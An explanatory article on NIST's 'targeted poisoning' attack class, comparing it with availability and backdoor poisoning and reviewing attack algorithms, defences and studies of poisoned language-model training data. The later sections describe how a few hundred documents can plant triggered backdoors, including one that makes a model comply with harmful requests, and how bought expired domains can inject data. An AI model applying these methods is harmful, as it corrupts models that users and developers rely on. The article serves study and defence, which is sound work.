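# Targeted Data Poisoning: NIST's Class of Training Attacks on Specific Inputs

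## What targeted poisoning is in NIST's classification

Targeted data poisoning is an attack in which someone tampers with some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model gives a wrong answer on one or a few chosen inputs but works normally on everything else. An attacker might use it to get one piece of malware past a scanner that still catches the rest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists targeted poisoning as a separate class in NIST AI 100-2, a reference document on attacks against AI systems and the defences against them.

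### How a model learns, and what poisoning does to it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories. Its developers start from examples with the right answers attached, such as e-mails that people have marked as spam or as legitimate. Write x for an input, y for its correct label and f for the model, so that f(x) is the label the model gives to x. The model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training consists of changing these numbers, step by step, so as to bring down the average loss over the n training examples:

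average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x_1), y_1) + … + loss(f(x_n), y_n)]

The loss for an example grows as the model's output gets further from the label. The model learns what spam looks like from the examples, not from a written rule, and each example slightly affects what it learns.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, either by inserting new examples or by modifying existing ones. The attack exploits the training algorithm, which treats the poisoned examples like all the others and lowers the loss on them too. Training finishes without visible problems and produces a model that fits its data, including the attacker's examples. The poisoning budget is the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training set. NIST uses a separate term, model poisoning, for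 attacks that directly change the model's parameters or the training process.

Language models learn on the same principle. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a long run of text, and the right answer is the token that actually comes next. Developers therefore need no human labellers at this stage and can use enormous amounts of material from the internet. Afterwards they fine-tune the model on answers that people have written as good examples. In OpenAI's InstructGPT pipeline, which Vassilev and colleagues use as their illustration, people then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and a last round of training teaches the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Each of these stages takes in data, so each gives an attacker an opening. Unlike a spammer,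 whose e-mail is labelled by somebody else, an attacker who plants a web page for pre-training also controls its labels, because the "correct" next word is whatever the attacker wrote.

### NIST AI 100-2 and its editions

The document began as a draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), by Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems, and the draft set out a taxonomy of these attacks. It appeared on 8 March 2023, and NIST took comments until 30 September. The first finished edition, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), followed in January 2024, although its number, AI 100-2 E2023, carries the earlier year. This edition already gave targeted poisoning its own section, between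 availability poisoning and backdoor poisoning.

The March 2025 edition added authors from the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, along with an index that gives each attack a number. NIST presented the index as a way for practitioners to refer to attacks precisely and consistently. Targeted poisoning is NISTAML.024. Since June 2025, the web page for Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 edition has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins, but the heading of the section on targeted poisoning gives the same number, so there is little doubt about it.

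Hamin, Vassilev, Oprea and two others (2026) published a draft of a further edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* on 9 November 2026 under a new number, SP 2400-102 E2026. It is open for comment until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems", where SI stands for super intelligence, and has a new index for them. The March 2025 edition is still the latest finished one.

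None of these editions is binding. Vassilev and colleagues describe the guidance as voluntary and add that it sets no legal standard and creates no legal defence. They want it to provide a common vocabulary, since machine-learning researchers and security engineers often use different words for the same attack, or the same word, such as "targeted", for different attacks.

The taxonomy sorts attacks along five axes:

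- the type of AI system, either predictive (it assigns a category or a number) or generative (it produces text, images or other content)
- the learning method and the stage of the model's life at which the attack takes place
- the attacker's goal
- the attacker's capabilities, such as control over training data or over the inputs the model later receives
- the attacker's knowledge of the system, from everything ("white-box") to almost nothing ("black-box")

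Targeted poisoning takes place during training. In its basic form, the attacker needs to control some of the training data but not later inputs. The attacker's knowledge can vary. NIST classifies attackers' goals using the usual categories of computer security. An availability breakdown stops other people from getting timely and reliable service, a privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its data, and an integrity violation makes the system fail at its task in a way that serves the attacker. For generative AI, NIST adds misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on a model. NIST lists targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) under integrity violations for both predictive and generative AI.

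The 2025 edition devotes a full section to targeted poisoning of predictive AI, and nearly all the attacks in that section come from experiments on image classifiers. It covers targeted poisoning of generative AI in only a couple of sentences, within its discussion of the supply chain.

The entries in the index are also not mutually exclusive, because some are named for the attacker's goal and others for what the attacker can do. Clean-label poisoning, for example, is listed under both availability and integrity because its name refers to a limit on the attacker's means. Model poisoning can also produce a targeted result or a backdoor. "Targeted" describes an outcome, which an attacker may reach by more than one method.

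### Three classes in one notation

NIST's online glossary, in an entry taken from the 2025 edition, defines a *targeted poisoning attack* as "A poisoning attack that changes the prediction on a small number of targeted samples." The definition is clearer when compared with the two neighbouring classes. Let f now be the model trained on poisoned data, and let y_p be a wrong label the attacker chooses.

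**Availability poisoning** raises a model's average error over all inputs until the model is no longer worth using. The earliest known poisoning attacks were of this kind. Vassilev and colleagues trace them to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms and a 2008 attack on spam filters. In the 2008 attack, Nelson and colleagues wrote spam containing long sequences of words from ordinary correspondence, and a filter trained on it began to flag legitimate mail.

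**Targeted poisoning** makes f(x_t) = y_p for a chosen input x_t, the target input. The attacker leaves x_t itself exactly as it is.

**Backdoor poisoning** makes f(T(x)) = y_p for any input x, where T adds a trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed the labels of those images to one class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and then assigned the class to any image with the patch.

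| | Availability poisoning | Targeted poisoning | Backdoor poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs fail | Inputs in general | The target input, or a few of them | Any input that carries the trigger |
| Must the attacker alter the input at the time of use? | No | No | Yes, by adding the trigger |
| What an accuracy test shows | A large fall | Next to nothing | Next to nothing, unless the test inputs carry the trigger |

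Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. An attacker using targeted poisoning doesn't have to do anything once training begins, and the target input may reach the model through someone who knows nothing of the attack. However, the attacker has to choose x_t beforehand. A backdoor attacker can choose inputs later, since the trigger works even on inputs that did not exist when the model was trained.

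Choosing x_t in advance is also harder than the notation makes it look, because x_t is strictly one exact input, such as a single image file or string of text. A second photograph of the same face or a rewording of the same question is a different input. Some researchers have widened the target to a subpopulation of similar inputs, which makes the attack more useful but the class of targeted attacks less clearly defined.

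### What an accuracy test can and cannot find

Suppose a classifier labels 9,500 of 10,000 test inputs correctly, an accuracy of 95 per cent. If an attacker causes it to mislabel one of those 9,500 inputs, its accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points, to 94.99 per cent.

For 10,000 inputs drawn at random, a measured accuracy of 95 per cent has a standard error from sampling of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), about 0.22 percentage points, which is more than twenty times the effect of the attack. The example also assumes that x_t is in the test set, where it accounts for one of 501 errors. If the testers draw their 10,000 inputs from a million possible ones, there is a 99 per cent chance that x_t is not among them and the changed prediction does not affect the measured accuracy.

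By contrast, an availability attack that lowers the same classifier's accuracy from 95 to 70 per cent adds 2,500 errors to the test, too many to attribute to chance. Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary monitoring of performance metrics usually detects availability poisoning. Targeted poisoning escapes such monitoring because the defender does not know which input to check. Anyone who knew x_t and its correct label could expose the attack with a single query.

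NIST's glossary entry for targeted poisoning does not mention overall accuracy. The phrase "a small number" excludes attacks that make a model fail everywhere, since those change far more than a few predictions. But an attack might change the answer on x_t and, as a side effect, lower the model's accuracy by three percentage points, which is 300 more errors in 10,000. NIST's wording leaves it unclear whether that is still targeted poisoning or a mixture of two classes.

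Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) are more explicit in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning attacks and defences. They define a targeted attack as one that makes the system misclassify the chosen samples but otherwise work as before for its legitimate users. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this framework inspired NIST's classification of poisoning, and Oprea is an author of both works, so NIST probably left out the second condition for brevity, not because of disagreement. The fuller definition is better for judging experiments because it requires measuring both the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the target input received the output the attacker wanted) and the accuracy on other inputs with and without the poison. A high success rate is weak evidence of a targeted attack if the model also performs much worse on other inputs.

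### Clean labels

Targeted poisoning is almost trivial if the attacker can write the labels as well as the examples. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker only needs to insert several samples with the label they want, and the model will learn the wrong answer. Researchers therefore mostly study the clean-label version, in which the attacker alters training examples but does not control their labels.

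This restriction matches how some real systems collect data. Companies that train malware classifiers gather files from platforms where anyone can submit them, and take the labels from antivirus signatures or another outside source, so an attacker can control a file's contents but not its label. Clean labels also make the poison harder to spot. A reviewer checking the training set for mistakes will find a picture of a dog labelled "dog", with alterations perhaps too slight to see. Correctly labelled examples can still teach a model a wrong answer about a different input, and how they do so depends on the attack algorithm.

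The concept fits language models less well. Pre-training text has no separate label for the attacker to leave unchanged, because whoever writes the text also writes the answer. Fine-tuning data is more like a classifier's training data when one person supplies the prompts and another supplies the responses.

### Where the word "targeted" comes from

The distinction between targeted and indiscriminate attacks is much older than NIST's document. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) sorted attacks on learning systems into eight kinds, using three axes with two options each. The first axis was influence, where a causative attack alters the training and an exploratory attack probes a trained model. The second was specificity, where a targeted attack aims at one point or a small set of points and an indiscriminate attack aims at a broad class of them. The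 third was the kind of harm, where an integrity attack lets hostile inputs through and an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

Under the 2006 scheme, a targeted attack can also be an attack on availability. In their 2008 work on spam filters, Nelson and colleagues built a "focused" attack of this kind besides their indiscriminate one. It filled spam with words likely to occur in one particular legitimate message, so that the filter would keep that message from its recipient. The 2006 scheme classes this as an attack on availability because a user loses access to legitimate mail. Under NIST's definitions it is targeted poisoning, and hence an integrity violation, because a single prediction has changed in the attacker's favour. NIST has in effect merged two of the older axes, pairing indiscriminate poisoning with availability and targeted poisoning with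 integrity. The result is simpler to use, but it has no category for targeted attacks on availability, even though the focused attack was among the first poisoning attacks demonstrated.

In NIST's name for the class, "targeted" means that the attacker has chosen a specific input, x_t. Elsewhere in the literature, especially in work on altered images, a "targeted" attack aims at a particular wrong output, while in an "untargeted" attack any error will do. Cinà and colleagues separate the two meanings by classifying attacks first by whether they are specific to certain samples, and then by whether they are specific to a certain error. For a chosen input with correct label y_t, the weaker aim is any wrong label, f(x_t) ≠ y_t, and the stronger is a particular wrong label, f(x_t) = y_p. NIST's glossary entry requires only that the prediction change, so the weaker aim satisfies it, though most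 published attacks aim for the stronger. The two aims are the same for a classifier with only two categories, such as a spam filter, because only one wrong label is possible. A classifier with ten categories has nine possible wrong labels, so producing a particular one is harder than producing any of them.

A typical backdoor is targeted in the second sense, because its output is fixed, but not in the first, because it works on any input that carries the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues blur this distinction in one passage, where they introduce targeted and backdoor attacks together as affecting a small set of target samples. For a backdoor, the set is small only because few inputs carry the trigger, and an attacker who can add the trigger at will can make the set as large as they like.

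### Poisoning and evasion

Evasion also produces a wrong answer on a chosen input, but the attacker leaves the trained model f unchanged and looks for a small change d to the input such that f(x_t + d) ≠ y_t. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. One well-known case that Vassilev and colleagues mention is a stop sign that a vision system mistakes for a speed limit sign. Targeted poisoning instead changes f and leaves x_t unchanged. A backdoor attack changes both the model during training and the input at the time of use.

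Evidence of evasion is in the input, which a defender can inspect when it arrives. In targeted poisoning, the input is ordinary, and any evidence is in the training data or the model's parameters.

With language models, poisoning of training data is easy to confuse with tampering at run time, because many applications fetch documents for the model to use while it is answering. An attacker can plant a false document in such a collection, which some researchers call "knowledge poisoning". This does not change the model's parameters, so the false answer disappears once somebody deletes the document, whereas deleting a poisoned document after training does not have the same effect because the model has already learned from it. NIST calls the capability behind an attack on fetched documents resource control and associates it with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions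 in material that the model reads at run time.

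## How poisoned examples change one prediction, and which defences hold

### A one-dimensional example

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Suppose its class A examples lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line and its class B examples at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, so every input below 5 gets label A. The target input x_t is at 3.5. An attacker adds one example at 3.4 with label B. This poisoned example is 0.1 away from x_t, closer than any other example, so the classifier now labels x_t as B. Only inputs between 3.2 and 3.7, the points halfway to the poisoned example's neighbours, change label.

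A classifier that took a majority vote among the three nearest examples would still label x_t as A, because the examples at 3 and 4 outvote the poison. The attacker would need a second poison close by. The poison is also easy to spot because it is the only B among the As. Clean-label attacks on images avoid this problem because a neural network classifies an image using numbers it computes from the pixels, and an image that looks like a frog to a person can still produce numbers typical of an aeroplane.

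### The attacker's optimisation problem

In a neural network each training example affects all the parameters, so an attacker can't simply place a poison next to the target. Write w for the parameters, D for the clean training data and P for the poisoned examples. The attacker's problem has two levels:

choose P to minimise loss(f_w*(x_t), y_p)

where w* minimises the average loss over D and P together

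The attacker may use only a few poisons and may change each one only slightly. P affects the first line only through the outcome of training, so an exact solution would mean tracing the effect of every pixel through the whole training run, which is infeasible for deep networks. Even approximations required a lot of computation. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one took the equivalent of 8,893 training passes through CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The two best-known attacks solved an easier problem instead.

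### Feature collision (2018)

The last layer of an image classifier separates the classes using a list of numbers, the features, that the earlier layers compute. Write φ(x) for the features of x. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, started from an ordinary image b of class y_p and looked for the image x that minimised

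‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the target. The second keeps the poison looking like b, so that an honest labeller labels it y_p. β sets the balance between the two terms.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested transfer learning, in which a developer takes an existing network, freezes the layers that compute features and trains only the last layer. The task was to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poisoned image, and it always succeeded. Average accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5 per cent. Fitting the poison rotated the last layer's decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, which left both the poison and the target on the other side. The attack always succeeded partly because the setting was easy. The last layer had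 2,048 weights for 1,801 training examples, so it could fit almost any labels.

A single poison failed when training could change all the layers. Training adjusted the early layers until the poison's features were back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. With 50 poisons made from varied images, each containing a faint copy of the target, the attack succeeded about 60 per cent of the time on one pair of classes. The attack also depends on knowing the victim's network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) calls feature collision reliable for "white-box" models, but a poison that collides with the target in one network may not in another.

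### Gradient matching (2020)

Training changes the parameters in small steps, and the gradient of the loss on an example determines which way that example pushes them. If attackers could insert x_t itself with the label y_p, its gradient would push the model towards the wrong answer. Geiping and colleagues designed correctly labelled poisons that together push in the same direction. They minimised

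1 − cos(gradient of the loss on x_t with label y_p, summed gradients of the losses on the poisons with their own labels)

where cos is 1 for two gradients that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They proved that if the angle stays below 90 degrees and the training steps are small enough, every step that fits the training data also lowers the attacker's loss. The proof assumes that the alignment lasts. The attacker can align the gradients only for one set of parameters, while the victim's network starts from random values and keeps changing. In the experiments the alignment did last, on average, when the training data contained the poisons.

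With 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, gradient matching succeeded in 90 per cent of trials on an 18-layer network trained from scratch, compared with 1.25 per cent for the feature-collision objective. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, poisoning 0.05 per cent of them gave a success rate of 80 per cent.

Randomly cropping and flipping training images, as many developers do, cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 32.5 per cent when the attacker had not planned for it, but only to about 91 per cent when the attacker had. In a benchmark with smaller changes to the images, poisons designed on one type of network worked 45 per cent of the time on that type but only 8 per cent of the time on another, VGG11. Designing them on several types at once raised the VGG11 figure to 35 per cent.

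### What an average success rate hides

Most of these success rates are averages over a few randomly chosen targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how much success varies between targets. They took the first 100 "plane" images in the CIFAR-10 test set and used gradient matching to push each one towards each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attacks. The attacker knew the training data and the network design and had a poisoning budget of 1 per cent. Each attack had eight trials with new random starting parameters.

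The average success rate was 78.94 per cent, but few attacks had a rate close to that. 58.67 per cent of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials, while 17.44 per cent succeeded in fewer than 40 per cent of their trials.

Xu and colleagues then tried to predict the difference without running any attack. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of correct answers that models give for an input during clean training. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 models and recorded their answers after each of 40 passes through the data. An input with a low EPA is probably close to a boundary between classes, so a small change can put it on the other side. Among plane images, attacks succeeded 93.83 per cent of the time on the 50 with the lowest EPA and 47.28 per cent on the 50 with the highest. Some of this gap may come from images that clean models already put in the attacker's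 class, which count as successes without poison.

EPA doesn't depend on which wrong label the attacker wants (y_p), so Xu and colleagues added two measures that do. The "poisoning distance" is the size of the smallest single gradient step that makes a clean model answer y_p. The second measure is a lower bound on the budget needed to reach the resulting parameters. Both were usually smaller for the wrong label that was easier to induce, but for horses, the easiest label had the larger poisoning distance.

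These measures separate extremes better than they rank ordinary inputs. Across 200 randomly chosen images, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was −0.144, so EPA explained about 2 per cent of the variation. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, EPA did not consistently predict success.

Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should report success on the hardest targets. That is the right test when an attacker needs one particular input misclassified. But an attacker who can choose among many inputs will pick an easy one, so the easy targets are the worst case for a defender. Readers can't judge either case from an average, so anyone claiming that an attack "works 79 per cent of the time" should also report the spread across targets.

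### Why filters and monitoring miss the poison

Outlier filters remove training examples that look unusual, often based on their features. These filters may catch feature-collision poisons, because a poison's features lie among those of another class. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) exploits this weakness by comparing examples with their neighbours. The same check would catch the poison at 3.4 in the one-dimensional example, since its three nearest neighbours are all As.

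Gradient matching does not require the poisons' features to be close to the target's, and Geiping and colleagues found that the poisons' features were spread out like those of clean images. They poisoned 4 per cent of CIFAR-10, or 2,000 images, and applied an outlier filter. On average, it removed 248 poisons and 252 clean images, leaving about 1,750 poisons in the training set. When the filter removed twice as many images, 467 were poisons and 533 were clean.

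Monitoring a model's accuracy does not reveal targeted poisoning, because one changed answer shifts the accuracy by less than the test's sampling error. Some older defences drop any training example that lowers the model's accuracy, but a targeted poison barely lowers it.

Defenders can search for a backdoor more easily than for targeted poisoning, because the same trigger must work on many inputs. Given a suspect model and some clean inputs, they can look for one small pattern that makes the model assign all of those inputs to the same class. In its March 2025 edition, NIST describes several such methods and notes that they generally assume a fixed pattern. Targeted poisoning leaves no shared pattern to find, because it causes a wrong answer only on a specific input, which the defender does not know.

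### Differential privacy

Some defences limit what any poison can do, whether or not anyone finds it. Differential privacy, originally a way to protect the people whose records are in a data set, adds random noise to training. It guarantees that changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. NIST credits *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) with proposing it as a defence against poisoning. If the outcome is the attacker's label on x_t, applying the guarantee once for each of k poisons gives

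Pr[f(x_t) = y_p with k poisons] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[f(x_t) = y_p with clean data]

If ε = 1 and a model would give the wrong label 1 per cent of the time after clean training, one poisoned example can raise that rate to at most 2.7 per cent, two to 7.4 per cent and four to 55 per cent. With five, the limit is 148 per cent, so it offers no protection. A 1 per cent poisoning budget on CIFAR-10 is 500 examples, and ε would have to be below about 0.009 to keep the limit under 100 per cent.

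In its January 2024 edition, NIST warned that the protection from differential privacy weakens once an attack uses several poisons. The 2025 section on targeted poisoning omits this warning and keeps only the point that differentially private models may be less accurate. The omission is unfortunate because most of the attacks in that section use many poisons. In practice, adding noise can protect a model more than the formula guarantees, but it greatly reduces accuracy. When Geiping and colleagues used noise to push the attack's success rate below 15 per cent on CIFAR-10, the model lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy.

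### Voting over separate partitions

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a guarantee that needs no noise. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of many partitions, the defender trains a separate model on each partition, and the models vote on every input. An inserted example goes into only one partition, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 250 models vote on a file, 150 for "malware" and 100 for "harmless". Each poisoned example can switch at most one vote from "malware" to "harmless", which narrows the gap by two. After 24 poisoned examples the count is still at least 126 to 124, so the answer can't change. A 25th could produce a tie. An attacker who alters existing examples may switch two votes with each one, because an altered example can leave one partition and enter another. The guarantee then covers 12 alterations.

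This suits targeted poisoning well because the defender can work out the guarantee for any input from its votes, without knowing which input the attacker has chosen. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger does not fool a model trained on clean data. NIST's 2025 edition cites the method as a defence against availability and backdoor poisoning, but not in its section on targeted poisoning.

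The drawback is that each model trains on little data, which for CIFAR-10 would be about 200 images with 250 partitions. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues used a budget of 500 in their experiments. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantee by using each example in several models. Further gains may be small, because *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the robustness of any defence. If the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit when its models can learn from as little data as possible.

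### Attacks on a whole group

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, widened the target from one input to a group of similar inputs, including ones the attacker has never seen. They added mislabelled examples from the group to the training data, so these were not clean-label attacks. On a face data set with 7,000 training images, about 38 poisoned examples per group raised the error in the five worst-hit groups by an average of 38.5 percentage points, while accuracy on other faces fell by 2.9 points.

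They also proved that some learners can't resist such attacks. Suppose n training examples come from k separate groups, and the learner decides about each group only from that group's examples. Then there is an attack with at most n/k poisoned examples that the learner has less than an even chance of withstanding. With 10,000 examples in 100 groups, 100 poisoned examples are enough. Intuitively, the smallest group has at most 100 genuine examples, and an attacker can match each one with a copy that has the opposite label, so that nothing in the data shows which half is genuine.

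NIST cites this result to support its remark that targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging to defend against", but the theorem is narrower. It covers nearest-neighbour classifiers and some simpler models, and the evidence that neural networks also decide group by group is only experimental. It also assumes that no person checks the data. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a carefully labelled validation set covering many groups might reveal an attack. The theorem doesn't contradict the voting guarantee, which covers a limited number of poisons and would normally stop applying before the attacker had added enough to match a whole group.

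### The best error any learner can achieve

In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) studied how well the best possible learner could do against an attacker who sees the training set and the target, then changes a fraction η of the examples. The learner chooses from a class of yes-or-no rules. The class's VC dimension d measures its flexibility as the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination.

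Hanneke and colleagues showed in 2022 that if some rule in the class is always right, the lowest achievable error is proportional to d × η. Chornomaz and colleagues solved the harder case, in which even the best rule makes mistakes. In that case, the smallest achievable excess over the best rule's error grows as √(d × η), apart from logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and η = 0.1 per cent, ignoring constants, the first formula gives an error of 1 per cent and the second an excess of 10 per cent.

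In this harder case the learner has to use randomness, and a coin can illustrate why. A learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and must guess the next one. Without poisoning, it is wrong half the time, whatever it guesses. Suppose it always guesses the side that came up more often. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows the next result and can change 100 tosses can nearly always reverse the majority when it is correct. The learner is then wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

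The learner can instead draw a cut-off at random between 40 and 60 per cent and guess heads only if the share of heads exceeds it. The attacker can still shift the share by one percentage point, but this changes the guess only if the cut-off falls within that one point of the twenty-point range, so the error rises from 50 to about 55 per cent. Seeing the cut-off before changing the tosses doesn't help the attacker, because the cut-off is usually too far from the share for a one-point shift to cross it. Chornomaz and colleagues proved more generally that for any randomised learner, there is another that does at least as well even when the attacker sees its random choices.

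The general method picks a rule at random, strongly favouring rules with few errors on the training data, a technique borrowed from differential privacy. It shows what is possible in principle but offers little reassurance about large neural networks, whose d is so high that d × η exceeds 1 even at small budgets, and the formula then places no limit on the error.

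## Poisoned data in the language model supply chain

Few developers write all the training data for their language models, and many start from a model that someone else trained. NIST classifies tampering with this outside data or these models as a supply-chain attack, because AI developers depend on outside suppliers much as software companies do.

### Four ways in

Outsiders' material enters a language model at four main points, and NIST's coverage of them grew between its two finished editions.

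| Entry point | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped web text | Poisoning 0.001 per cent of a web-scale dataset can cause targeted failures, and attackers can buy expired domains that a dataset links to | Keeps the example of the domains but not the figure |
| Instruction data | Remarks only that fine-tuning may also be open to poisoning | Names instruction tuning as a target |
| Human preference data | Does not name it as a target | Names it, and notes that developers may deliberately gather it from many people |
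| Third-party models | Deals mainly with model files that run malicious code when somebody opens them | Has a separate section on models with a built-in backdoor or targeted behaviour, and warns that backdoors can survive a user's own fine-tuning |

The 2025 edition's main example of targeted poisoning in generative AI fits the class poorly. In it, a model summarises badly whenever a query contains a particular "trigger word or phrase". If the attacker has to add the phrase, the attack is a backdoor under NIST's definitions. It is closer to targeted poisoning if ordinary users type the phrase anyway, as they might type a company's name.

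### How many documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models are harder to poison during pre-training. Researchers used to state the poisoning budget as a share of the training data, which suggested that they were, since an attacker would have to supply more text to make up 0.1 per cent of a larger dataset. The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger followed by random text.

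With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents.

This attack is backdoor poisoning because the model still works for anyone who doesn't enter the trigger. Souly and colleagues call it denial of service, which suggests an attack on availability. Their fine-tuning experiments also tested backdoors. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama learned to comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, both with 1,000 clean examples and with 100,000.

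The near-constant number of poisoned documents may not hold for targeted poisoning. A backdoor trigger can be a string that appears nowhere else, so nothing in the clean text contradicts what the model learns about it. But a false claim about a well-known subject competes with the true statements about it, and a larger dataset contains more of them. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pre-training backdoors persist through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

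### False beliefs without a trigger

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, came closer to targeted poisoning. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. Three of their four attacks used triggers and were therefore backdoors, but the fourth, "belief manipulation", had no trigger.

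This attack used 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, with planted dialogues that always favoured the same side, such as HP printers over Epson ones. Each pair had 50 questions. Forty were used in the planted dialogues, and the other ten were kept out of training to test the model.

After fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers about both products and facts more often than clean models did. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, one poisoned model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave wrong areas for both states. Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences between poisoned and clean models on eight standard benchmarks.

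This is targeted poisoning in a looser sense than NIST's, because the target is a question in any wording rather than one exact input. Zhang and colleagues call the change global, meaning that it reaches every user, but it affects only the chosen comparisons. Their measure is lenient, since it counts a success whenever the model gives the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite one, however small the difference. They also used a large amount of poisoned data, 0.1 per cent of the dataset, which would be a billion tokens in a dataset of a trillion. They did not test belief manipulation with less than that. Their attack that worked with 0.001 per cent was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish.

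In a *Nature Medicine* study of January 2025, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 per cent of the tokens in The Pile, a public collection of training text, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched clean models on the benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical models. The attack used no trigger, so it is closest to targeted poisoning, with a medical topic as the target. The benchmark result is more worrying than the small share of poisoned data, because even tests of medical knowledge failed to detect the errors.

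### Instruction and preference data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so a few examples make up a larger share. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean pairs of instructions and answers from 20 tasks plus ten poisoned pairs from another task. In the main results, that other task was writing a poem from a title. The poisoned poems mentioned either a fixed word chosen by the attacker, such as "Guatemala", or any member of a chosen category, such as the countries of Central America. An attack succeeded if the fine-tuned model's poems did the same.

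Across 16 versions of the attack, the average success rate was 38.8 per cent, but for 11 of the 12 models at least one version succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time. The highest rate was 91.5 per cent. On other tasks, the planted content appeared in an average of 0.47 per cent of answers, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point. Success fell from 34 per cent for 100-word answers to 12 per cent for 1,000-word answers.

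Sun and colleagues, including Oprea, who co-wrote NIST's taxonomy, call this a targeted attack because the task alone, without a trigger, produces the poisoned behaviour. But it targets every request for a poem, so it is closer to attacks on subpopulations than to NIST's targeted class. The harm is also mild, since a poem that mentions Guatemala does not mislead anyone. The experiment does not show that ten examples could make a model give false answers to factual questions.

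The 2025 edition cites a 2023 backdoor attack on human preference data by Rando and Tramèr. A model trained on poisoned comparisons dropped its safety restrictions whenever a prompt contained a secret word.

### Whether an outsider's text reaches training

In all these experiments the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, but a real attacker has to find a way to get it there. Carlini and colleagues studied this problem in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023). Some publishers of image datasets distribute only a list of web addresses, and some of the domains on these lists had expired. They calculated that for 60 dollars an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01 per cent of either of two large datasets. They also estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia just before the site saves one of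 its regular public copies.

Zhang and colleagues used the Wikipedia estimate to calculate that an attacker could poison 0.27 per cent of the training data for OLMo, an open language model. That figure depends on Wikipedia supplying 4.3 per cent of the data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer dataset for the same family of models.

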